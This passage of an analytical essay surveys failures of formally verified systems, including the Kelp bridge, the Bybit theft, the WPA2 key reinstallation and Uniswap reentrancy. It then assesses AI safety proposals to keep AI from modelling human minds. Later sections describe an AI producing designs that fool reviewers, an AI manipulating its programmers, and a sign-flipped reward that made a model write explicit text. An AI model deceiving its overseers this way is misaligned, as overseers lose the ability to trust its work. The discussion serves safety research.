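One false statement was enough because Kelp's bridge required only one verifier. Kelp and LayerZero dispute whose fault that was. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) blamed Kelp for ignoring advice to use several. According to The Block's *Kelp DAO shifts blame to LayerZero for $292 million exploit*, Kelp replied that a single verifier was LayerZero's documented default and that LayerZero had confirmed it was appropriate. LayerZero's later report says Kelp had reduced the number of verifiers from two to one. The Block's *LayerZero issues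 public apology for Kelp DAO exploit response* (2026) reports that in May LayerZero conceded it should not have been the only verifier for high-value transfers.

### Naming every principal

Two days after the theft, Runtime Verification, which had verified Safe's early contract, published *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026). The firm points out that an audit of Kelp's contracts could not have found the weakness, because it lay in a setting. It proposes modelling the whole system. Engineers would list every principal the system trusts and every property it should guarantee, then trace which properties fail if each principal is compromised.

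A model of Kelp's bridge would include the verifier and what an attacker could do by compromising it. A compromised verifier could forge any message, and one message could release everything the bridge held, about $1.07 billion at the time. The thief could then use the stolen tokens as collateral at lenders such as Aave and borrow other assets before anyone reacted. The analysis suggests requiring more verifiers and limiting how much can move at once.

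Runtime Verification sells this kind of modelling, and the article ends by inviting readers to get in touch. The firm also had the advantage of working backwards from a known attack. The case still supports its main point rather well, partly because the article got a detail wrong. It describes the money as protected by "a single key" and the verifier itself as compromised, but LayerZero's investigation later found that the key was safe and the data were false. A forged statement does the same damage however the attacker obtains it.

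Something similar happened with Bybit. Two weeks before the theft, Josselin Feist of the security firm Trail of Bits predicted that any billion-dollar theft in 2025 would come from "an operational security issue", not a smart contract. On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) suggested that the attackers had compromised several signers' devices. Investigators instead traced the intrusion to Safe and found that nobody had broken into Bybit's own systems. Feist had correctly predicted the kind of failure, but not how it would happen.

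The same exercise would have been useful at Bybit. Safe's web page determines what the signers read and what their devices receive, so an attacker who controls the page can get all three signatures by altering it, if the signers don't check their devices. Requiring three signatures protects against one dishonest employee, but gives little protection against a mistake that all three make for the same reason. An analyst could find this weakness without a theory of psychology, by asking what happens if signers approve whatever the page shows them.

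The model doesn't include probabilities for any of this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker could deceive each signer one time in ten, independently of the others. The chance of getting all three signatures is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. Now suppose that all three signers rely on one page, that an attacker has a one in 100 chance of controlling it, and that each signer skips the device check nine times in ten. The chance is then 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about seven in 1,000. A model that includes the page can show that the second calculation is the right one, but the one in 100 depends partly on what a developer will download, and the nine in ten depends on the signers' habits. Runtime Verification writes of weighing remedies against the risk that the model has quantified, but such a model quantifies only the size of the loss.

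Without likelihoods, it is hard to know when to stop adding possible points of compromise to a model. Safe's page depended on a cloud account, the account depended on several developers, and each developer depended on every program he or she had installed. Compromising any of these might lead to the same loss. What the model includes also affects the answer. If it treats each verifier as one indivisible principal, two verifiers look twice as hard to compromise as one, even if both read from the same two servers.

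The method of attack also affects the choice of defence. Better protection for the verifier's signing key would have been a natural response to Runtime Verification's account, but it would have done nothing against false data. A second verifier with its own data sources would have helped in either case, so a designer who doesn't know the method should prefer that kind of defence.

The danger of relying on a single verifier was also known. LayerZero says its published guidance warned against it. Kelp says LayerZero separately told it that the arrangement was fine, and both accounts may be true. A model would have made the consequences harder to overlook, but someone would still have had to act. Runtime Verification itself says that modelling doesn't guarantee safety.

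### Leaving people less to decide

If designers can't predict whom an attacker will fool, they can try to ensure that the attacker gains nothing by fooling someone. Login keys that follow the FIDO2 standard, for example, tie each credential to the web address it was created for. If an imitation of a bank's website fools a user, the key still won't log in there, because it has no credential for the imitation's address.

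FIDO2 keys, which Communications of the ACM mentions in discussing the industry's response to Bybit, would probably not have prevented any of the deceptions at Safe or LayerZero. At both companies, the attackers took over sessions after the developers had logged in properly. Bybit's signers were using Safe's real page at its real address, so a key tied to that address would have worked as usual.

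At Safe, the attackers tried to register their own authentication device, which could have given them lasting access. Amazon's service rejected the request because it requires fresh authentication for such requests from temporary sessions. This automatic check didn't depend on what the developer believed or noticed. It slowed the attackers, but the access they still had was enough for the attack. LayerZero has since shortened its sessions and now checks the device on every administrative request instead of only at login. This should make a stolen token less useful on another machine, but an attacker who controls the developer's own computer may still be able to work from there.

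Safe also added an automatic check. Rivas and colleagues found that its server now rejects any proposal whose signature doesn't match the transaction. This would have stopped the script used against Bybit, which sent a mismatched signature. But an attacker who controls the page could submit the substitute transaction with its matching signature and change what the page displays to the other signers.

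LayerZero's verifier no longer signs for any bridge that relies on it alone, so a customer can't choose that arrangement by mistake. A customer could still rely on another company's verifier alone, since the underlying protocol permits it.

A delay between approval and execution gives people time to cancel a bad transaction. Drift had no such delay, and the Wilson Center recommends one for large withdrawals. The defence still depends on human judgement, because somebody has to watch the queue and recognise that something is wrong.

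The strongest candidate for Bybit was a guard, an extra contract that can block a Safe wallet's transactions even after enough owners have signed. Ackee Blockchain, which audits Safe's contracts and several guards, describes one called ScopeGuard. It rejects delegate calls to contracts that are not on an approved list, and it can restrict ordinary payments to approved addresses. The thieves' contract would not have been on Bybit's list, so the guard would have blocked the transaction despite its three signatures. But guards work only with Safe version 1.3.0 and later, and Bybit had not upgraded. SlowMist calls it a hypothesis that a guard would have saved the money, but the rule is simple and the substitute transaction plainly breaks it.

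A guard also has to block transactions that would remove it, or a thief could trick the owners into signing one of those first. Somebody also has to write the list of approved addresses, and whoever can change it later is another party a thief could deceive. Ackee suggests that in some cases the owners can permanently give up the right to change the list. A deceived signer then can't add a thief's address, but the company can't add a new address of its own either. To use one, it would have to move its money to a new wallet through the addresses already on the list.

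## Attacks that fit neither group, or need both

Rowhammer depended on how memory chips behave, and the Bybit theft depended on how people treat a familiar screen. Some failures of verified systems depended on neither, including the leak through seL4's exclusive monitor and a similar flaw in Wi-Fi that affected nearly every phone and laptop.

### A Wi-Fi key installed twice

WPA2 is a protocol that encrypts the traffic between a device and a Wi-Fi router. In 2005, researchers published proof sketches of the security of its core components. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke it without guessing the network's password, as Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) recount in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*.

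The device and the router first agree on a fresh key in a handshake of four messages:

1. The router sends a random number.
2. The device picks its own random number, computes the key from both numbers and a secret that the two already share (usually based on the password), and sends its number back.
3. The router computes the same key and sends a message protected with it. The device then installs the key, which means that it starts encrypting with it and sets its packet counter to 0.
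4. The device confirms, and the router installs the key too.

The key and the counter together produce a string of bits that encrypts one packet. The counter goes up with every packet, so the string should never repeat. Because messages can get lost, the router resends message 3 if it receives no confirmation. An attacker between the router and the device can block the confirmation and let the repeated message 3 through. The device then installs the same key again, resets its counter, and encrypts new packets with strings it has already used.

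Let P₁ and P₂ be two packets encrypted with the same K, and let ⊕ be the operation that gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match. The attacker sees C₁ = P₁ ⊕ K and C₂ = P₂ ⊕ K. For example, if P₁ is 0110 and K is 1011, then C₁ is 1101. Much network traffic is predictable, so the attacker may know P₁. The attacker can then compute P₁ ⊕ C₁ to get K, and C₂ ⊕ K to get P₂.

The result was worse on Linux and Android 6.0. They cleared the key from memory after installing it, as the Wi-Fi standard suggested, so the second installation used an all-zero key.

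The earlier proofs showed that the key stays secret and that each side is who it claims to be. Both statements remained true, because the attacker never learns the negotiated key. But the proofs didn't cover key installation, so anyone relying on them for the safety of the traffic was also assuming that a device installs each key only once. The standard allowed a device to reinstall a key, and radio noise could cause this even without an attacker.

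Vanhoef had the idea for the attack while rereading OpenBSD's Wi-Fi code. He saw the call that installs the key and wondered what would happen if it ran twice. This required no knowledge of radio hardware or anyone's incentives. An attacker does need equipment to block messages, but protocol analysts normally assume that the attacker controls the whole network.

The protocol was hard to repair by informal argument. Vanhoef and Piessens suggested countermeasures, the standards body adopted a slightly different one, and in 2018 the pair found ways around both. Cremers and colleagues, who by then knew which details had mattered, built a model that included installation, repeated messages and a power-saving mode, and let the attacker exploit a reused counter. Their automated prover found the attacks when the model had no countermeasures, and proved that the keys stay secret with certain later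 ones.

A simpler search can find the same bug in finished software. *The Closer You Look, The More You Learn* (2021) had Wi-Fi programs send an encrypted packet after each handshake and inferred a diagram of each program's behaviour from its responses. Any path through the diagram on which the first packet number appears twice reveals a reinstallation.

The newer WPA3 has flaws in its specification too. *What a Mesh* (2026) presents the first formal analysis of its handshake and reports several previously undocumented flaws, including deadlocks, though not all of them lead to practical attacks. The attempt at verification exposed these flaws, so they did not escape a proof, but finding them also depended on reading a specification closely.

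### Bugs around three verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for such failures systematically. They examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several machines, and found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Shim layer (unverified code linking the verified part to the network and disk) | 11 |
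| Specifications | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| The verified protocols | 0 |

Several shim-layer bugs came from assumptions that public documentation contradicts. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate packets. When a packet arrived twice, the server applied the old update again and could overwrite newer data. In Verdi, a client could put a line break inside a request, and the server would treat the text after it as a separate command.

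Nine of the eleven made servers crash or hang. That doesn't contradict a proof that the answers are correct, and neither Verdi nor Chapar was meant to prove that servers keep responding.

The bugs in the verification tools differ from the other cases because they undermine the theorem itself. IronFleet's build tool stopped reading the verifier's output too early and missed the message that the prover had crashed. It could then approve any program, including one that asserted something false. An attack that exploited such a bug would not count as an escape from a verified model, because the proof was bad.

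When a specification is weak, the theorem is true but guarantees less than its users may expect. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to disable the code that discards duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known the specification didn't cover this.

The researchers searched for protocol bugs for more than eight months and found none, while users and developers of four comparable unverified systems reported 12 such bugs in one year. Verification therefore seems to have worked well where the developers applied it. The study didn't cover hardware or operating systems, so it can't show how common design errors are compared with hardware failures. There are also no known attacks on these prototypes.

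Most of the bugs were easy to trigger. The team's testing tools, which duplicate packets, interrupt disk writes and feed false statements to the verifier, detected 13 of the 16. In *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, Antithesis, a company that sells testing, describes similar problems in ordinary software. The formal specification of Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, covers only the core of the protocol, and programmers' assumptions about the rest can be wrong.

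### A token that calls back

The first version of Uniswap, in which a trade should leave the product of the two reserves unchanged, lost money to an attack of this kind. Uniswap's *Pool Liquidity* reports that the contract passed a "lightweight formal verification". *Formal Verification and Incentive Simulation as Necessary Complements in Smart Contract Security* (Erins, 2019) explains that this verification covered the pricing rule and the main trading functions but assumed that the traded token was "well-behaved".

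Each token is a separate contract that the exchange calls to move tokens. Under the ERC777 standard, the token notifies the sender during a transfer, which lets the sender run code before the exchange has finished the trade. *Compositional Security for Reentrant Applications* (Cecchetti, Yao and colleagues, 2021) simplifies the attack to a pool holding 6 units each of tokens X and Y. The attacker starts with 12 X, sells 6, and uses the notification to sell the other 6 before the first sale finishes.

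| Event | X in pool | Y in pool | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| First 6 X arrive; pool owes 3 Y but hasn't paid | 12 | 6 | 72 |
| Second sale: pool receives 6 X and pays 2 Y | 18 | 4 | 72 |
| First sale resumes: pool pays the 3 Y | 18 | 1 | 18 |
| Attacker buys back 12 X for 2 Y | 6 | 3 | 18 |

The pool misprices the second sale because it calculates the price from a product of 72. The attacker ends with the original 12 X and 3 units of Y for free. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that both contracts look secure in isolation. The exchange depended on the token not passing control to an untrusted party partway through a sale, but had no technical way to enforce this.

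Auditors from ConsenSys Diligence had found the flaw by asking what would happen if a token did not behave as expected, and disclosed it in January 2019. Thieves used it in April 2020. The total loss was $25.3 million, according to The Block's *Ethereum's ERC777 token standard faces scrutiny after $25M Open Finance exploits* (2020), but that includes an attack on the lender Lendf.Me. The Uniswap pool lost only about $300,000, according to DeFi Rate's *imBTC Uniswap Pool Drained For ~$300k In ETH*.

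Someone could have found the flaw without knowing that the thieves wanted money. Checking only whether the product stayed at 36 would have shown it falling to 18. But the problem with the manipulated price oracle could be detected only by looking at prices on other markets.

Erins suggests that a tool could in principle discover the Uniswap attack by searching over possible token contracts, but in 2019 there were far too many to search in practice. His tools needed seven hours to find one valid transaction for the function that withdraws money from the pool.

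### An equation nobody had proved

MakerDAO, whose auctions failed in March 2020, had a well-known accounting rule called the Fundamental Equation of DAI. Under this rule, the total amount of DAI should equal the debt of all vaults plus any debt without collateral. Developers had known the rule since 2018 and believed it was provable. *When Invariants Aren't* (Barry and Kirstein, 2022) describes a counterexample that an automatic prover found in 2022.

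For each type of collateral, the contract stores a base amount of debt and a rate that grows as fees accrue, and the debt is the product of the two. Suppose the base amount is 100 and the rate is 1.1, so the vaults owe 110 DAI. One function can lower the rate to zero, and it correctly reduces the recorded total of DAI by 110. The function that sets up a new collateral type checks only that the rate is zero, so it can now run again and set the rate to 1. The vaults then owe 100 DAI, but this function doesn't add 100 to the recorded total.

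No money was at risk, because only MakerDAO's governance and trusted contracts can call these functions. People had believed this equation for about four years without checking it, until a proof attempt exposed the error. The error hadn't escaped an earlier proof, because nobody had proved the equation before.

The flaw resembles several of the others, in which an operation runs twice: a device installs a key twice, a server applies an update twice, an exchange starts a second sale inside the first, and a contract sets up the same collateral twice. For any operation, an auditor can ask what happens if it runs again, without knowing why anyone would repeat it.

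### A dishonest participant

In 1978, Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two people confirm each other's identity. Alice sends Bob a random number and her name, encrypted so that only Bob can read them. Bob returns her number with one of his own, encrypted for Alice. She sends his number back, encrypted for Bob. Since only Alice could have read Bob's number, he concludes that he is talking to her.

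A well-known formal analysis from 1989 took the participants to be honest. In 1995, Gavin Lowe described an attack by Mallory, a legitimate user who cheats:

1. Alice starts an ordinary session with Mallory, sending him her number and name.
2. Mallory encrypts them again for Bob and sends them on, pretending to be Alice.
3. Bob replies with both numbers, encrypted for Alice. Mallory can't read the reply, so he passes it to her.
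4. Alice takes it for Mallory's reply and sends him Bob's number, encrypted for Mallory.
5. Mallory sends the number to Bob, who now believes that Mallory is Alice.

Lowe's remedy was for Bob to include his own name in his reply. Alice, expecting Mallory's name, would then stop.

This attack could be found without insight into why a member of the system would betray the others. Lowe also found it with FDR, a program that explores every state of a small model. The model gave the attacker, Mallory, an identity and a key of his own and let Alice start a session with anyone, but it contained nothing about why he would cheat. A wider list of permitted actions was enough, and a designer could arrive at that list by assuming the worst case, that any participant may do anything. Thinking about treacherous colleagues might have prompted somebody to make that assumption sooner.

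Widening the list caused little difficulty here, because the repaired protocol is secure even with dishonest participants, but it is harder with passwords. *Small Leaks Sink Great Ships* (2026) adapts an earlier model of WPA2 so that the attacker can also obtain keys based on easily guessed passwords. The prover needs only the extra permission, not an account of why people choose bad passwords. But if the attacker could obtain every key, no protocol that depends on secret keys would be secure, so deciding which keys to expose takes some knowledge of minds, specifically of which passwords people choose.

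### A circuit board between processor and memory

Some server processors encrypt a protected program's memory so that even the machine's owner can't read it. Cloud companies offer this to customers who don't want to trust the company with their data. In autumn 2025, researchers presented several cheap devices that defeat the protection. A team that included researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built one of them, Battering RAM, for about 50 dollars.

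The attack uses a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. While the machine starts up, the board passes every signal unchanged, so the processor's checks detect no problem. Later the board alters the address signals, which redirects reads and writes to other locations. The attacker can then copy encrypted data and put the copy back after the program has replaced the original. The processor accepts the old data because its encryption doesn't record when data were written.

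A proof about a program on such a machine would assume that a read returns the last value written. Building a device that breaks this assumption takes physical knowledge. Intel and AMD responded that their protection doesn't cover physical attacks of this kind, much as seL4's developers assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

Whether that exclusion is reasonable depends on incentives. A burglar would struggle to reach a server in a guarded building, but the cloud operator's technicians handle the machines every day. A large cloud company would risk its business by spying on a customer. In some blockchain networks, however, strangers run the protected machines and could profit from the secrets inside. The WireTap paper, which describes another of the 2025 devices, showed what its attack would do to such networks.

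Adding "the operator may alter the hardware" to the list of permitted actions would be too broad, because an operator who may alter the processor itself can defeat any protection that depends on it. To allow for a 50-dollar board but not for a laboratory that takes chips apart, the designer has to judge what operators can afford and what they would risk. The designer therefore needs knowledge of incentives as well as physical knowledge, even though building the board takes only physical knowledge.

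The attack itself can need both kinds of knowledge if the attacker is an outsider. An outsider who has to persuade a technician to fit the board needs an understanding of people as well as a working board.

### Knowledge of design

The Wi-Fi, Chapar and Uniswap cases need a third group, because calling them physical or economic would misdescribe how people found them. This group could be called knowledge of design, meaning knowledge of what the published code, standards and manuals for a system and everything connected to it allow. An attack belongs in this group if someone with those documents, but without physical knowledge or knowledge of incentives, could notice the false assumption, make it fail and break the security property.

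A group defined only by what it lacks would be a catch-all. These cases also have something in common, which is that a published description permits what the proof, or the people relying on it, assumed would not happen:

| System | Assumption | What the published description allows |
|---|---|---|
| WPA2 | A device installs each key once | A router may repeat message 3 |
| Chapar | Each update arrives once | UDP may duplicate packets |
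| Uniswap, version 1 | A transfer finishes before the sender can trade again | An ERC777 token notifies the sender during the transfer |
| seL4 on ARMv6 | The model contains every storage channel | The processor has an exclusive monitor that programs can set and read |
| Needham–Schroeder | Participants are honest | Anyone with a key can start a session |

The test also excludes some cases, because no one could have learned from a document that rivals would fail to bid in MakerDAO's auctions, or that Bybit's signers would approve a transaction without checking their devices. The cache attack on the KTH hypervisor is mixed, because bypassing the hypervisor's check took knowledge of the design, while stealing the AES key also took physical knowledge.

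The boundary between the two groups moves as researchers publish their findings. Kim and colleagues had to test memory chips to learn how to flip bits, but an attacker today can read their paper. If every published finding counted as documentation, Rowhammer would now belong with the Wi-Fi attack, and eventually every other known attack would too. Only documents available before anyone discovered the attack should therefore count.

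## What a ban on modelling human minds would forbid

Some AI safety researchers have proposed building AI systems that know a lot about machines but very little about people. A ban on modelling human minds would still allow such a system to study code, standards and memory chips, so it could look for many of the false assumptions behind security proofs. It might also be allowed to consider a trader, a bidder or a person signing a transaction, depending on what exactly the ban forbids.

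### Three proposals

*Behaviorist genie*, an entry on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI safety, describes an AI whose designers keep it from modelling minds "in more detail than some whitelisted class of models". It may use only the kinds of models of people that its designers have approved in advance. A genie, in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's terminology, is an AI that carries out a series of limited tasks for its user. "Behaviorist" alludes to the psychologists who studied what people do without referring to what they think. The hope is that this AI could still do important things with technology and would be easier to build safely, for instance because the restriction would keep it from manipulating its programmers.

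Enforcing the rule would be hard. According to Arbital, the designers might need a reliable way to tell whenever the AI was modelling a human or something humans had partly affected, which would include market prices, road maps and nearly all computer code. Human monitors could approve each new subject before the AI thought about it, but they would struggle to keep up if it asked for a new one every second.

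In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) call for more research on AI that works without models of people, though they don't consider their arguments decisive. They define a human model broadly, to include anything an AI learns from what people say they want, choose or approve of, as well as any imitation of human thinking.

Their main argument is that audits are less reliable when the AI understands the auditors. Suppose an AI designs a transit system for a new city, and people review the design before building it. If the AI knows a lot about transit but nothing about the reviewers, a design that looks good to them is probably good. An AI that also knows what the reviewers like may produce a design that only looks good.

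Suppose, for illustration, that one design in ten is good, and that reviewers approve 90% of good designs and 10% of bad ones. Out of 1,000 designs, they approve 90 good ones and 90 bad ones, so half of the approved designs are good. If the AI has learned to make bad designs attractive and 60% of them pass, reviewers approve 90 good designs and 540 bad ones, so only one approved design in seven is good.

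A ban wouldn't completely remove this problem. Developers who keep rejecting and repairing an AI until its designs pass will also unintentionally select for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this selection pressure to be weaker because it acts less often.

The audit argument applies unevenly to an AI that looks for gaps in security proofs. If the AI reports an attack on a memory chip, engineers can test whether the bit flips, however persuasive the report is. But if it reports that an assumption is safe, no experiment can confirm that nobody will ever break it, so people have to rely on their own judgement of the AI's reasoning.

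Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that developers with a sound theory of how to build a safe AI might still introduce a bug when they build it. A faulty AI that knows what people value could do worse things than one that knows only about puzzles. OpenAI had a small accident of this kind in 2019, while training a language model to write text that people rated highly. A coding error reversed the sign of the reward. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model learned to write fluent text that was always sexually explicit.

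*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes STEM AI, a system that learns only from abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Its developers would also inspect its internal workings to check that it wasn't thinking about anything else. Hubinger points out that an AI that considers only its own technical problems could still create another AI that considers people.

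### Three readings of the ban

None of these proposals includes a list of approved models. There are at least three plausible lists, each longer than the one before:

- Under the strict reading, the list is empty, and the AI may not model agents at all.
- Under the payoff reading, the AI may model agents who always choose whatever earns them the most.
- Under the statistical reading, it may also use recorded frequencies of human behaviour, but it may not represent what anyone believes, trusts or overlooks.

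| What the AI wants to consider | Strict | Payoff | Statistical |
|---|---|---|---|
| An auction in which no bid arrives | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| A bidder who maximises profit | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| A bidder who stays away because bidding costs too much | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| The recorded share of employees who click on false links | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
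| An employee who clicks because she trusts the sender | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Under the strict reading, the AI can still consider a missing bid, because an auction contract can receive a bid or not, just as a server can receive a packet or not. A worst-case analysis covers both possibilities without a model of why a bidder would stay away. But the AI then can't dismiss any possibility as unlikely, so it has to treat an auction with no bidders as seriously as one with a single bidder.

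Under the payoff reading, the AI can explain some cases in which nobody acts, for instance by a shortage of money or a high transaction fee. But it may also make the mistake that MakerDAO's designers presumably made, of expecting that somebody will always take a bargain. To avoid this, the AI has to allow for the possibility that nobody will act for reasons it can't explain, as it already could under the strict reading.

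A recorded click rate lets an AI estimate how likely an attack is to succeed. Suppose past tests show that 4% of employees click on a certain kind of fake link. If 100 employees receive one and decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is 1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰, or about 98%. An AI under the strict reading could assume only that any recipient might click. If one click can compromise the system, the two approaches lead to nearly the same advice. They differ more when an attack needs several people to make a mistake, because then the rate determines whether the attack is likely to work.

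The statistical reading is the hardest to limit. A rate for all employees describes nobody in particular, but an AI could ask for the rate among new employees, on Monday mornings, when the message mentions a late invoice. Twenty such yes-or-no details give more than a million combinations, so even ten million recorded messages would provide an average of only about ten for each. The AI would have to fill the gaps by generalising from similar cases, and a natural way to do that is to work out what makes a message convincing.

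It also matters whether the rule forbids an ability or a way of achieving it. Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to attribute mental states to others and predict their behaviour. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) defines it the same way. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues require something more specific, a coherent causal model of how mental states produce behaviour (*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, 2026). They found that GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, came close to human judgements on a simple task but failed on a logically equivalent one. Its predictions of what people would do also often didn't fit its conclusions about what they were thinking.

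GPT-4o might satisfy a rule against representing mental states and still predict people well enough to mislead them. A safer version of the statistical reading would allow only broad rates recorded in advance for a fixed list of situations.

### Whether a profit-maximiser counts as a mind

The payoff reading makes sense only if a profit-maximiser doesn't count as a forbidden model of a mind, but there is a respectable argument that it does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several ways of predicting what a chess computer will do. Someone could work from its circuits or from how its designers meant it to function, but the easiest way is usually to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules. Dennett called this taking the intentional stance, and he held that anything whose behaviour it reliably predicts really does have beliefs and desires.

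A profit-maximiser fits this description closely. To predict its next move, an AI needs to know its goal, which is money, and have some account of what it knows about prices. Rivals complicate the model, because the best bid depends on what others will bid, and their bids depend on what they expect others to do. The AI is then reasoning about expectations of expectations, which looks a lot like modelling minds.

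Similar mathematics also describes things that nobody believes can think. Light passing from air into water takes the quickest route between two points. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that firms may look like profit-maximisers even if their owners choose at random, because the firms that lose money disappear. Many bidders in MakerDAO's auctions were bots, and an observer could predict their behaviour by reading their code.

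An AI can often search for profit without modelling a trader. Even the strict reading allows it to check whether some sequence of trades leaves an account with more money than it had at the start, because that is a question about balances. The payoff reading also allows it to predict that somebody will make those trades.

*On Emergent Social World Models* (Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows how little a profit-maximiser resembles a person. Nora has 20 euros to divide and means to offer Ben half, but a glitch records her offer as 1 euro. Ben frowns and rejects it, so under the rules of the game he gets nothing. An AI under the payoff reading can calculate that Ben now has 0 euros, but it would have expected him to accept, since 1 euro is more than none. It also could not represent his belief that Nora is trying to cheat him.

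The purpose of the ban is probably a better guide here than the definition of a mind. Kumar and Garrabrant fear that an AI with a good psychological model could infer what mistakes people will make and what they will overlook. Modelling a simple profit-maximiser could help an AI work out how large a bribe to offer, so the payoff reading still carries some risk. But a simple profit-maximiser has no misplaced trust and no lapses of attention, so modelling one gives an AI little help in deceiving anybody.

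### The cost in usefulness and oversight

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, objected that AI without human models would be much less useful. He argued that each bit of information about what people want halves the range of things an AI might do, so 20 bits narrow it to about a millionth of its original size. The most useful systems will gather the most bits and interpret them correctly, and a system that has done so understands people well.

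An AI that examines security proofs is a favourable case for the ban, because the theorem already states much of what its users want, such as that one program must not change another's memory. The theorem is less helpful for choosing what to report when the AI has found a thousand ways for assumptions to fail and its users have time to read only ten.

Shah also worried about oversight. People can train an AI by scoring only its results, or by also judging its reasoning. Judging the reasoning may catch bad habits early, but it also teaches the AI about the judges. Developers who want to keep the AI ignorant of people would have to give up much of this feedback. The AI would then have to learn to reason largely by trial and error, and people might find its methods hard to follow.

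Scott Garrabrant replied that a ban makes another kind of oversight easier, which is looking inside an AI to inspect its thoughts. Inspectors might learn to distinguish thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but he thought it would be much harder to distinguish innocent thoughts about people from manipulative ones. Shah agreed that the two approaches carry different risks, and that it was worth steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. But he still thought an approach based on human feedback was more than a hundred times as likely to work.

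How much each side's argument matters depends on what the AI is for. Shah was considering whether AI without human models could make the future go well. Hubinger similarly doubts that STEM AI could help make later AI systems safe, because that work requires thinking about people. A tool for finding gaps in proofs has a narrower purpose, and its users can consult people about whatever it leaves out.

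A sceptical comment on the Arbital page makes the more basic objection that if an AI is safe only until it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in another way. This is a good reason not to rely on the ban alone. But Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about bugs still holds, because they want to limit the damage from faults that developers have failed to notice.

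### Traces of people in tasks and data

Kumar and Garrabrant raise a difficulty with their own proposal: almost any task contains information about the people who set it. A transit system is for human passengers, and even an abstract puzzle reflects what its designer found interesting. The same is true of the material an AI would study to find gaps in proofs. Programmers name variables and write comments for other programmers, and a list of assumptions shows what its authors worried about.

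An AI can learn a surprising amount from such traces. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) note that OpenAI's GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from occasional scraps of it in English training documents.

In *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, the law professor Martin Skladany proposes a narrower ban that faces the same difficulty. He wants lawmakers to keep research in behavioural economics and neuroscience out of training data, including work on herd behaviour, loss aversion and how framing affects choices. Developers would document what they had removed, and governments could reward anyone who got a model to reveal forbidden content. Skladany concedes that an AI might discover these human weaknesses from how people communicate. That seems likely, since advertisers and swindlers exploited them long before economists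 named them.

A ban could still be useful without removing every trace, because its purpose is to prevent particular harms. Knowing that programmers prefer short variable names won't help an AI much in deceiving them. But nobody knows how many harmless traces add up to a useful model of a person.

### Removing knowledge from AI models

The existing systems closest to the proposals are narrow ones, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and programs that learn Go by playing against themselves. Leading general-purpose models learn from enormous quantities of human writing, some of which developers filter out. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal data, pornography and other harmful content before training, but it doesn't list knowledge of how people think among the material removed.

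Research on filtering training text has concentrated on subjects such as medicine and biology, often as stand-ins for knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. Rathi and Radford trained a classifier to label individual tokens (words or parts of words) as medical, and removed those tokens. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns. It was about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. It did little better than guessing on two medical exams, while its scores in other subjects did not noticeably fall. Removing whole documents was far less effective, equivalent to a thirtyfold reduction in computing power.

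But filters make mistakes. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes removing text related to biological threats, deliberately taking out too much to avoid missing any. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that a classifier from *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous text, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. It would have discarded more than 8% of the training data.

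Shilov and colleagues tried to reduce the harm from such errors by reserving a small part of the model for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as biology could change only that part, which they erased after training. The method slowed learning of general knowledge by 6%. In a separate test, they trained small models on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. Unlabelled Spanish text still changed mainly the reserved part.

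A model can also relearn what its developers removed. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with regular training steps that made the model worse at medical text. Their largest model, with about a billion parameters, then needed 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone to catch up with an unfiltered model. This was still only about 2 million tokens, or 0.01% of its original training data. The model also got worse at biology, the nearest subject they wanted to preserve, though much less than at medicine. An AI that worked with people every day might relearn about them this way without anyone intending it.

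Medical knowledge is also much easier to filter out than knowledge of minds, because it has its own vocabulary. Tsvilodub and colleagues use a story in which Tom leaves his keys in a bowl and goes for a run, and Mia moves them to a drawer while he is out. A reader who expects Tom to look in the bowl first has understood that he holds a false belief, yet the story contains no psychological terms. A filter that removed every text from which a model could learn to make this inference would discard most fiction, news and correspondence.

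Losing that much text would hurt a model's performance. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that, with enough computing power, the best filter for training a language model can be no filter at all. That result concerns general performance, not the removal of a chosen ability, but it suggests that large models can learn even from poor-quality text.

Instead of filtering, researchers can look for the relevant parts of a finished model and switch them off. Tsvilodub and colleagues did this in 20 language models. They compared each model's internal activity on questions about mental states with its activity on similar questions that didn't involve mental states, such as what an outdated bus schedule shows. They then switched off the units whose activity differed most, up to 1% of them.

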